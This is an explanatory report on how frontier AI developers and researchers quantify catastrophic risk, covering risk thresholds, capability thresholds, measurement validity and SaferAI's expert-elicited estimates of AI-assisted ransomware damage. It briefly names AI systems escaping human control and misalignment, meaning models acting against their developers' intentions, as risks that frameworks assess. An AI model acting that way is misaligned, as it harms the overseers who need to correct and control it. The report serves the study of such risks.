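# Quantified catastrophic-risk estimates in frontier AI safety frameworks

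## Risk numbers in AI safety frameworks and the uses they can have

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer explains how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, called frontier models. These risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on essential services, and AI systems that escape human control. To apply the policy, the developer has to judge how dangerous a model is. The numbers used in that judgement are test scores, measured differences in how people perform with and without the model, and, less often, quantified risk estimates, which give the probability of a harm, its size, or the two combined.

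Specialists disagree about how far to rely on numerical estimates of catastrophic risk from AI. Some want developers to state in figures how much risk they accept, as regulators do in aviation. Others answer that nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model well enough to base a decision on the result. A company that produces a risk number may use it to make decisions, let it replace expert judgement, or show it to outsiders as evidence that the company decided responsibly.

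### How frameworks spread

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept of a frontier AI safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework a few months later, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including thirteen that had no framework yet. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and xAI among the thirteen and gives their deadline as the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published policies as of December 2025,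 enough for outside researchers to score them against each other.

According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), companies typically use their safety frameworks to describe how their systems could lead to catastrophe, which safety measures would be adequate at a given level of capability, and how they will make sure they follow the policy. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

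The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) quotes the passage that lets a company define these thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the context of deployment. A company can therefore meet the commitment without stating a probability. Most have chosen capability thresholds, which METR finds in nine of the twelve policies.

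*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, a body of leading AI developers, gives the industry's explanation for why risk figures are scarce. AI developers have no equivalent of the component failure records that nuclear engineers can often use, so their estimates remain mostly qualitative, and the figures that do appear often come from consulting experts.

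### The risk equation

Safety engineers treat risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Where the harm comes from deliberate misuse, the likelihood itself has two parts, how often people try and how often they succeed:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success per attempt × harm per success

In a hypothetical case where ten groups a year attempted an attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and a success killed one million people, the expected toll would be 10 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 deaths a year. But in roughly 99 years out of 100 nobody would die, and in the remaining year a million people would.

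This kind of average does not distinguish a rare disaster from a steady toll, since road accidents that killed 10,000 people every year would give the same average. Regulators in other industries often address this by setting a separate limit for each scale of accident, so that the permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. Koessler and colleagues find that separate limits are much more common than a single limit, at least where regulators count fatalities.

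Campos and colleagues propose that developers express the risk they tolerate as probability times severity per unit of time. This is the same quantity, with the attempts included in the yearly probability. Where severity is hard to measure, they accept a numerical limit on the probability of a scenario described in words. Their example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

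Separating the factors makes it easier to see who would have to supply each one. A developer can study how its model affects an attack's chance of success, but it knows far less about how many people want to carry one out. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments have the intelligence about malicious actors while companies know about capabilities and usage, so neither can estimate every factor alone. Errors in the factors also multiply. If each factor in the example could be ten times too high or too low, the true product could be anywhere from 10 to 10 million deaths a year.

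A new model changes one of the factors in the calculation. Suppose the chance of success is 0.1% with the AI models already on the market, and a new model would raise it to 0.2%. Expected deaths would rise from 10,000 to 20,000. The extra 10,000 is the new model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other available models already pose. If safeguards blocked nine-tenths of the new model's added help, the chance of success would be 0.11% and expected deaths would be 11,000, of which the new model would account for 1,000. The risk that remains after safeguards is called the residual risk.

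A risk estimate for a model is conditional on what its developer does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects the comparison of AI development to a throw of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that people can change the size of the risk by their actions. His objection applies to a single, unconditional probability of catastrophe, but not to an estimate that specifies the model, the safeguards and the users.

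### From test scores to residual risk

Most numbers in AI safety frameworks measure something far removed from deaths or damage. One way to order them is by how much a reader must assume to turn each one into an estimate of harm.

Of the numbers used in AI safety frameworks, benchmark scores are the furthest from an estimate of risk. A benchmark score is the share of test questions or tasks that a model gets right. Estimating expected deaths from this score requires showing that success on the test carries over to practical work, that people who intend harm would use the model, and that they could complete the steps it doesn't help with. METR notes that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, emphasise quantitative benchmarks far more than most other companies do.

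Some proposed measures are even less directly related to risk. EU law uses a threshold of 10^25 training operations to select models for closer scrutiny. Koessler and colleagues regard training computation as a very imperfect proxy for risk, suitable only as a first filter. Late in 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on AI capability based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI publishes, because they come from the company's internal code.

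Uplift is more closely related to harm because it is the increase in someone's ability to cause harm that comes from using a model, against a stated baseline. In a trial, one group attempts a task with the model and another without it, and the difference between their results is the uplift. Microsoft uses uplift to define its levels of weapons risk. A model is at the medium level if it gives an expert with a doctorate some assistance with a known threat. It is at the high level if it gives such an expert meaningful uplift towards a novel threat, or a moderately skilled person meaningful uplift towards a known one. Microsoft gives no figures for "some" or "meaningful", though the distinction between the levels depends on these words. It argues that qualitative thresholds leave it flexibility while the practice of risk assessment is young.

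When a company quantifies uplift, the starting probability matters as much as the relative increase. A model that doubles the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds a hundred times as many successes as one that doubles it from 0.1% to 0.2%. Koessler and colleagues therefore want increases in risk stated in absolute terms, and note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

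A scenario probability is the likelihood of a described event. Campos and colleagues suggest linking tests to such probabilities through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists where data are lacking. A panel would judge which cybersecurity task a model must master before the probability that a criminal group gets malware into an S&P 500 company rises by 10 percentage points. Tasks chosen this way would form the benchmark. Its scores could then be interpreted in terms of harm, though that interpretation would depend entirely on the panel's judgement.

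Expected harm multiplies the probability of each scenario by its losses. Residual risk is expected harm recalculated with safeguards in place, so it also requires an estimate of how often the safeguards fail against someone determined to get around them. It is the figure most directly relevant to whether to release a model, and the hardest to obtain. Anthropic states conclusions of this sort in words rather than numbers. Its *Risk Report* for August 2026 rates the expected harm from known misalignment, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, as "low", and severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice as "very unlikely".

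The choice of baseline can distort any figure that measures a change in risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. If the baseline moves up with every release, the total risk can grow while each increase looks small. For example, a company or a whole industry could accept any model that adds no more than 10% to the existing risk. After ten releases that each added 10%, the risk would be about 2.6 times as high. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges this "risk creep" but also says that a developer that keeps a fixed historical baseline may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards.

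### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards once reached. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to the company, Astra can, given suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. This describes what the model can do without estimating how likely an attack is or how much damage one would cause.

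A risk threshold is a stated level of probability and severity of harm above which the risk is unacceptable. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one such event in 114,155 plane-years. Nuclear regulators have similar numerical safety goals.

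The difference between risk thresholds and capability thresholds is easy to lose because companies use the terms loosely. Koessler and colleagues note that what OpenAI called "risk thresholds" in 2023 were capability thresholds under the paper's definition. Two equally capable models can pose very different risks, depending on whether they are open to everybody or only to vetted users, how many people want to misuse them, and how well society has prepared its defences. When setting capability thresholds, companies have mostly asked whether serious harm is possible and paid less attention to how likely it is, which Koessler and colleagues think can make the thresholds too strict. Ziosi and colleagues add that when safeguards respond to capability alone, a developer finds it harder to justify the size of a given safeguard, because there is no harm scenario to measure it against.

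A capability threshold also assumes some view of what risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) commits the company to keeping risks "below acceptable levels" through safety and security measures. Someone has to decide what level is acceptable, with or without a number, before anyone can judge whether those measures suffice.

For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. To derive a capability threshold, analysts start with the acceptable level of risk and work backwards through the risk equation. Suppose, in the invented example above, that a regulator would accept at most 500 additional expected deaths a year. With ten attempts a year and a million deaths per success, a model may raise the chance of success by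 no more than 0.005 percentage points. Analysts would then try to identify the ability that would produce such a rise by tracing the steps from using the model to causing the harm. That ability becomes the capability threshold, and evaluators can test for it without estimating deaths each time.

Proponents see several advantages in basing safety limits on estimated risk. Measuring cyber and biological dangers in the same unit lets a company compare them and put its effort where it prevents the most harm. Linking an estimate to a rule makes the estimate more likely to be used, and setting a limit in advance makes it harder to argue later that whatever risk emerged was always acceptable. Regulators can also let companies choose how to stay below the limit.

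Koessler and colleagues' main objection to risk thresholds is the quality of the estimates. There is little incident data, researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail, and the possible uses of a general-purpose technology are hard to list. Setting a numerical limit also means putting a value on human life. The limit gives a company a motive to produce low estimates, and because the process is subjective, the company can do so with what the paper calls an "added veneer of plausibility". As a partial remedy, they suggest having each assessor estimate only one step of the scenario. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions alongside other considerations, but should not determine them until estimates become more reliable.

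Campos and colleagues want a tighter link, in which developers first set the tolerated level of risk and then derive pairs of measurable conditions from it. If a capability indicator reaches a certain value, an indicator of how well the safeguards work must reach a matching value, or development stops. Both groups accept that companies already choose a tolerated level of risk implicitly whenever they release a model, and both would rather see regulators choose it. They disagree about whether an explicit but unreliable estimate should be binding. A tenfold error in the estimated number of attempts would also shift the derived capability limit tenfold, so the least reliable estimate limits how safe a binding rule can be. If a company leaves the number out, the error remains, but the assumption about attempts is unstated and nobody outside the company can dispute it.

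### Whether the measure captures the concept

No one can observe catastrophic risk directly, so every number discussed so far is a proxy for it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, analyses this problem using measurement models, a social-science tool for connecting unobservable concepts with observable data. For example, a model of an offender's risk of committing another crime may use criminal history and involvement with drugs as its data. She reads the first version of Anthropic's policy in the same way, with the company inferring a model's AI Safety Level from test results, the conditions of deployment and the findings of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

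Kasirzadeh then considers the safety level's validity, which is how well it reflects catastrophic risk, and its reliability, which is how consistently different evaluators would arrive at the same level. A measure can be reliable but have low validity, as when a benchmark returns nearly the same score on every run but tests knowledge that is of little use to an attacker. The levels are also ordinal, which means they rank models without stating how much worse level 4 is than level 3, so they can't be used as values in the risk equation.

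She questioned the levels' validity partly because Anthropic's first definition of a catastrophe covered only devastation that an AI model directly caused. That definition leaves out several models that each fall below the threshold but together exceed it, as well as indirect paths, such as an arms race that makes war more likely. She also warned that a red team may find nothing because it lacks the skill or imagination of a real attacker, and she found no adequate mechanism to hold a developer responsible for placing a model at too low a level. Anthropic has rewritten the policy several times since, so her remarks on its wording apply to the 2023 text, but the question of whether a level measures what it is meant to measure applies to any framework.

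*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes three similar weaknesses in AI risk measurement. Internal validity is poor if a model does well because of some feature of the test, such as questions that were in its training data. External validity is poor if test results do not carry over to real use. Construct validity is poor if a test for an abstract property such as deception measures something else. The usual statistics do not capture these errors, so a test score of 80% with a margin of error of two points may still be off by an unknown amount as a measure of risk.

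### What counts as a catastrophe

A probability of catastrophe means little until its author defines the event, and definitions differ by orders of magnitude. California and New York set the legal threshold at a level that a single bad industrial accident could reach. Anthropic's original policy set it much higher, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect in July 2026, addresses harm on an existential or global scale. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers share no standard quantitative definition.

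| Where the definition applies | Harm that counts as catastrophic |
|---|---|
| California and New York law | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| UK National Risk Register, as the Frontier Model Forum reports it | More than 1,000 deaths, or tens of billions of pounds in damage |
| Anthropic's policy of 2023, as Kasirzadeh quotes it | For example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
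| Anthropic's policy of 2026 | Existential or global-scale harm |

A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would be a catastrophe under the two state laws, but it would fall below the financial threshold in the British register and far below Anthropic's 2023 threshold. Smaller disasters are usually more frequent than larger ones, so a developer could truthfully report a very low probability of catastrophe by its own definition while the same evidence pointed to a much higher probability by California's. This is an inference from the definitions, and no evidence cited here shows a company choosing its definition in order to report a lower probability. Kasirzadeh objects that companies have not justified their thresholds, which leaves them open to manipulation by anyone who wants a system to count as lower risk. One argument for a high threshold is that it lets a developer concentrate its strictest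 measures on preventing irreversible harm.

The period over which harm is counted also matters. Koessler and colleagues consider limiting harm that occurs within twelve months, which would suit a company's yearly planning, but point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years, in which case the resulting harm would not be counted.

### Decision use, substitution and legitimation

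A number has a decision use if a different value would have led to a different decision. In the invented example, the estimate had a decision use if the company would have released its model at 1,000 additional expected deaths a year but not at 10,000. If the company would have released the model at either value, the estimate had no decision use, however carefully the analysts calculated it.

Substitution occurs when a number or scoring rule settles a question that experts would otherwise have judged case by case. The historian Theodore Porter, in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), argued that such rules appeal to politically weak officials. When outsiders attack officials who are not trusted to use their own judgement, those officials turn to calculations that seem to leave them no discretion. Porter's main American case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed increasingly formal cost-benefit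 analysis for its dams and waterways as rival agencies, railways and electricity companies challenged its projects. British actuaries of the mid-nineteenth century, by contrast, resisted pressure from Parliament for uniform calculations and insisted that judging an insurance company's soundness took professional discretion. If Porter's account carries over to AI, developers can be expected to adopt numerical rules where outsiders distrust them most, whether or not the measurements have improved. Substitution can still be an improvement, because a fixed rule is harder to bend for a favoured product than an expert's opinion, although it also ignores whatever its writers did not think to count.

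A number is used for legitimation when it serves mainly to show others that a decision was made responsibly. In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), Martha Feldman and James March observed that organisations gather a lot of information they never use, collect some of it after they have in effect decided, and ask for more while ignoring what they have. They explained this partly by incentives, since people blame managers for deciding with too little information but seldom for collecting too much. The other part of their explanation was symbolic, because in a culture that prizes rational choice, gathering information is a way to show that one is competent to choose.

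John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt the formal structures their surroundings regard as proper because doing so brings support and resources, and then keep those structures only loosely connected to daily work. They called this decoupling, and they expected decoupled organisations to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap. The accounting scholar Michael Power applied related ideas to risk management. In *Organized Uncertainty* (2007) he described how formal risk management became a way for organisations to demonstrate good governance, and in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) he argued that it leads professionals to protect their reputations against blame.

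The sociologist Lee Clarke studied the case nearest to AI, preparation for disasters nobody has experienced. In *Mission Improbable* (1999) he examined plans for cleaning up very large oil spills, evacuating the area around a nuclear power station and recovering from nuclear war. He called these plans "fantasy documents". The planners made the unknown look manageable by likening it to something familiar, for example by treating the evacuation of a region after a nuclear accident like an ordinary evacuation. Clarke did not think such planners were generally lying, and many believed in their plans.

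None of these authors studied AI companies, so their work offers only expectations to check. Clarke's work calls for caution here for at least one reason, which is that AI developers cannot rehearse a catastrophe but can test some of the steps that lead to one. For instance, they can test whether novices using a model succeed at a laboratory task, and the results can show that the developers were wrong.

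### How to tell the uses apart

An outsider with access to the right documents could look for evidence that a company used a risk estimate in a decision. The simplest evidence is timing. If analysts finished the estimate after the company had announced a release date, it cannot have informed the choice of that date, though it may have affected the safeguards. An estimate finished earlier did not necessarily inform the choice, because managers can commission a study to support a course they already favour.

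A risk estimate's influence on a decision is easier to judge if the company set a rule beforehand, such as "above this value we delay", because observers can then see which value would have changed the outcome. If the rule leaves no room for other considerations and the company follows it, the number also replaces case-by-case judgement. Without a rule, observers have to work out from minutes or testimony what the company would have done had the figure been different.

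A company's response when a model reaches a threshold is harder to judge, because the company may have good reasons to revise the threshold. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra had neared the Critical level for cybersecurity. Anthropic reworded its capability threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and called the change a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy. Its August report lists further updates to that threshold and to the one for novel biological and chemical weapons. The dates alone do not show whether a company changed a threshold to let a model pass or to fix a poor definition. To find out, one would have to apply the old and new wording to the same test results and see whether the conclusion changes.

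A risk figure's audience can also indicate its use. A figure that appears in a public report but not in the papers given to the decision-makers probably served to reassure. Outsiders can rarely check this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model advances to the next stage, with a possible further review by the company's Safety Advisory Group and oversight from a board committee. Outsiders would need to see the papers for such a review, rather than a public description of the procedure, to know whether the reviewers were given a risk estimate.

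Finally, organisations have a reason to check the risk estimates they rely on and to avoid checking those they publish only for show. Checking an estimate of catastrophic risk cannot wait for a catastrophe, and ten years without one would hardly distinguish a risk of 1% a year from a risk of 5%. The probability of such a decade is about 90% in the first case and about 60% in the second. A company can instead check the intermediate steps, such as whether experts correctly forecast the result of an uplift trial, whether safeguards failed as often as the estimate assumed, and whether attempted misuse was as frequent as expected. Published corrections of such forecasts would be good evidence that the company takes its numbers seriously.

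These observations may support different conclusions, because one number can have several uses at once. A company might estimate residual risk before a release and add a safeguard because the figure was too high. It might then turn the calculation into a scoring rule that replaces a full expert review of the next model, and quote the result to a regulator. The estimate would have changed a decision, replaced a judgement and helped to justify the outcome. Publicity is therefore weak evidence that a company ignored its own figure, and careful use in one release is weak evidence of careful use in the next.

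## Estimating the annual damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are easier to quantify than most severe AI risks because they happen every day, police forces and security companies count them, and analysts can state their cost in money. There is much less evidence about biological risks. SaferAI, a research organisation, therefore chose cybercrime as the first test of a general method for turning AI test scores into estimates of yearly damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

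The method is a form of probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts break an accident into events, assign each a probability and combine them. Engineers developed the technique for machinery such as nuclear reactors. Applying it to AI misuse means modelling criminals, who choose their targets and change their plans when blocked. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) uses broad bands of likelihood and severity, each spanning orders of magnitude, while SaferAI asks for a specific estimate of every step, with a range around it.

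### Scenarios and a baseline without AI

The first of the method's six steps is to choose which attacks to model. The methodology paper lists attackers, targets and kinds of attack that can be combined in 560 ways. The cyber study models nine of these, ranging from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state's top unit. The team preferred attacks with past cases on record, dropped implausible pairings such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The study's finding that AI raises the damage in seven of the nine scenarios is therefore weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

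Next, the team splits each scenario into parameters. These follow the usual risk equation, with the number of attempts divided into two factors:

damage per year = criminal groups × attempts per group per year × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is calculated by multiplying the chances of success for its steps, because every step must succeed. SaferAI took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, and left out any step whose failure would not stop the attack. It treats each remaining step as either succeeding or failing, although real attacks often succeed in part.

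The third step is to estimate the damage criminals would do without useful AI. The study gives a full calculation for one scenario, in which groups of about ten criminals attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. The criminals use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and also threaten to publish stolen data.

The team estimated the number of such groups from partial evidence. It assumed that there were 700 affiliates, meaning criminals who attack with ransomware supplied by a larger operation, and that about 200 of them were groups of the right size. It then assumed that 40% of these groups attack firms of this size, that 40% of those use both forms of extortion, and that 29% of the remainder get in by the route the scenario specifies. This leaves about ten groups. Industry reports support some of these percentages, but the figure of 200 is an assumption. Sources disagreed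 on the share of groups that use both forms of extortion, so the team chose the most readily usable figure.

Every parameter has a low, a most likely and a high value. The team thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the low one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. The three values are 1, 10 and 40 for the number of groups, and 75, 200 and 500 for attempts per group per year. The team had estimated a realistic limit of about 150 attempts from staff time, and a figure of 350 from past attack counts. The most likely value of 200 is a compromise between the two and exceeds the team's realistic limit.

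Nine steps of the attack can fail. No single step stops more than half of the attempts that reach it, but together they leave a 6.4% chance of success. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an expected $165,000 in ransom, because the team assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the baseline is:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

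Murray and colleagues compare this result with outside data. Ransoms account for about $20 million a year of the estimated damage, which would scale up to about $600 million across all ransomware affiliates. The analysis firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in ransoms worldwide in 2024. The agreement is encouraging, although errors in the separate factors could cancel out. The comparison also covers only ransoms, while recovery costs make up four-fifths of the estimated damage.

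The method relies on outside experts to review each baseline. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, Murray and colleagues altered three of the 12 probabilities in a model before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The test was useful, but it involved only one reviewer and deliberate errors.

### From benchmark scores to changed estimates

The fourth step is to choose indicators that connect an AI model's abilities to the parameters. SaferAI used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of about 40 hacking-competition tasks, which SaferAI ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them, and SaferAI ranked its tasks by difficulty with the help of a language model.

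The team linked each parameter that AI might change to one of the two benchmarks, but some of these links are indirect. For example, neither benchmark tests negotiation with victims. The team used Cybench for the chance that a victim pays because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well criminals could encrypt files.

The method also assumes that an AI model that can do a hard task can do every easier one. The best BountyBench agent the team knew of had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The team added these ranks to get 113 and treated the agent as able to do the first 14 tasks, whose ranks add up to 105, although it had solved only two of them. A different conversion rule could have given the same agent a different ability level and therefore a different damage estimate.

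In the fifth step, experts estimate how each parameter would change as AI models become able to complete harder tasks. In an earlier SaferAI pilot study, experts used Cybench tasks to estimate the probability of a single step in an attack. The cyber study extended this to the whole ransomware scenario. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part.

For each estimate, the experts had to assume that a given benchmark task was the hardest an AI model could complete more than 90% of the time. They then estimated one parameter for criminals with full access to that model. There were ten parameters with five tasks each, so every expert had to make and explain 50 estimates in each of two rounds.

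SaferAI used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons as a group, then answer alone again, and the organisers combine the second set of answers. For each question, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Asking for the confidence level separately is a way to reduce overconfidence.

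The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Part of the difference may arise because probabilities are capped at 1, while quantities are not. Some of the disagreement was about how criminals organise themselves. Several experts argued that joining an established ransomware operation takes money and a reputation, which AI does not supply, while others expected newcomers to manage without joining one.

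Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group average, as they should if they took their colleagues' views as evidence. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some hardly adjusted their ranges. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

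### Language models as estimators

Such a panel takes up to a month of part-time work for one scenario. SaferAI therefore used human experts only for the ransomware scenario and had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produce estimates for all nine scenarios. The team prompted the model to answer as five specialists, such as a threat analyst and a malware engineer. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

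In the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts' estimates, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply across the steps, so the experts' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times the model's. Nobody has measured the true values, so agreement on individual steps does not show that either set of estimates is right.

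In two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by states, the language model's estimates imply that the AI of late 2025 reduced the damage. Its written explanations suggest that AI tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But at least part of the apparent reduction may come from the language model's tendency to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same. Murray and colleagues suggest that their results may still be useful for setting priorities, but a distortion that affects some scenarios more than others would also affect their ranking.

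### Combining the estimates

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which carries the ranges through to the final figure. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each parameter from a curve fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies the values. It repeats this 100,000 times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is, given the experts' answers.

The curves for quantities have a mean of (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the number of groups had outer limits of 1 and 40 and a most likely value of 10, the mean would be (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) ÷ 6 = 13.5. A long upper tail raises the mean above the most likely value for every parameter that has one.

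The table gives the low, most likely and high values for the ransomware scenario. The estimates for AI-assisted attacks come from the language model. "Late-2025 AI" refers to the best benchmark results at the time of the study. The last column is for an AI model that can do every task in both benchmarks.

| Parameter | Without AI | With late-2025 AI | With AI that masters both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
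| Criminal groups | 1 / 10 / 40 | 4 / 12 / 58 | 5 / 18 / 64 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 / 200 / 500 | 71 / 215 / 588 | 72 / 250 / 712 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 0.4% / 1.6% / 15% | 1.3% / 4.4% / 18% |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.3m / $0.65m / $1.5m | $0.28m / $0.70m / $1.8m | $0.38m / $0.76m / $1.5m |
| Total damage per year | $102m | $8.8m / $103m / $1.75bn | $30m / $196m / $2.9bn |

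The totals of $102 million and $103 million are not directly comparable, so their closeness does not show that AI made no difference. The $102 million baseline is the product of the most likely values, while the $103 million is the most common result of the simulation, which can be far below such a product when the distributions are lopsided. Likewise multiplying the published most likely values for late-2025 AI gives about $260 million, but this is only a rough indication, because Murray and colleagues warn that combining most likely values is statistically unsound. They compare averages instead, and by that measure this scenario is one of the seven in which AI increases the damage.

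The interval for late-2025 AI runs from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a factor of about 200. It reflects uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not variation from year to year. Damage limits of $50 million and $1 billion would both fall inside it, so a developer using such an estimate would also have to decide how confident it must be that the damage stays below its limit.

These figures describe older AI models. OpenAI has since placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, so the last column may be a better guide to current models. But once models can do every task in a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them, and SaferAI would have to find harder tasks and repeat the elicitation.

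The estimate also differs from the one a developer would need before a release. It assumes that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI model, so it does not measure residual risk. It compares a world with AI to a world without it, so it does not isolate the marginal risk of one developer's model. It also leaves out new defences. Murray and colleagues propose adding a factor for the chance that criminals get past a model's safeguards, but they omitted it because determined attackers could still get around the safeguards of leading models. A developer could supply that factor from its own tests, but it would have to estimate the effect of rival models separately.

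### Starting from the global total

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) start from the worldwide damage from cybercrime and ask how much AI might increase it. They want to translate different companies' thresholds into a common minimum that outsiders can check. Their baseline of $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, comes from a study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who surveyed 27 earlier estimates and combined British and American victim surveys with data on security spending.

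The estimate depends heavily on what counts as damage. The central baseline of $500 billion a year includes spending on defence but excludes stolen intellectual property and harm to reputations. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about one-thirtieth as much, and Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI figure as a lower bound. If an AI model raised worldwide damage by 1%, the extra cost would be $5 billion a year at the central baseline, and between $1 billion and $10 billion across the baseline's interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

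Anterola and colleagues divide the total among several kinds of attack. For each kind, they apply the risk equation with and without AI and take the difference. They then multiply the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and can be higher if the model is published for anyone to download. They describe their evidence as weakest for this factor.

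Apart from the baseline, the numbers in the cyber calculation are what the paper calls "author-calibrated priors for illustration", meaning that the researchers chose them to show how the method works. They suggest replacing these numbers with structured expert estimates, incident data and audited measurements of safeguards. The calculation is meant to inform the choice of thresholds, not to determine whether a model is released.

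SaferAI's ransomware scenario amounts to about 0.02% of the $500 billion baseline. A decision-maker would want to know AI's effect on all cybercrime, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that covering much of it accurately would take many more scenarios. Anterola and colleagues cover all cybercrime, but they have to assume how it is divided among types of attack and how much AI changes each type.

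### Whether to split the question

Both calculations depend on the assumption that people estimate the parts of a problem better than the whole. Critics of decomposition reply that asking experts directly about the whole may work as well. An expert who has seen many attacks may have a good sense of how often they succeed without being able to give a probability for every step. Murray and colleagues accept much of this, and note that a detailed model inevitably leaves out some routes that an expert's overall judgement might have included. Experts who estimate narrow steps may also have different attacks in mind, so their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could happen.

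In experiments on simpler questions, reported in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong compared direct estimates with estimates that people built by multiplying parts. Splitting the question improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and uncertain, and often reduced it otherwise. Yearly damage from AI-assisted crime is uncertain, which favours splitting, but splitting helps most when people know the parts better than the whole. That is plausible for the cost of recovering from an attack, which surveys measure, but much less plausible for the number of people AI will draw into crime.

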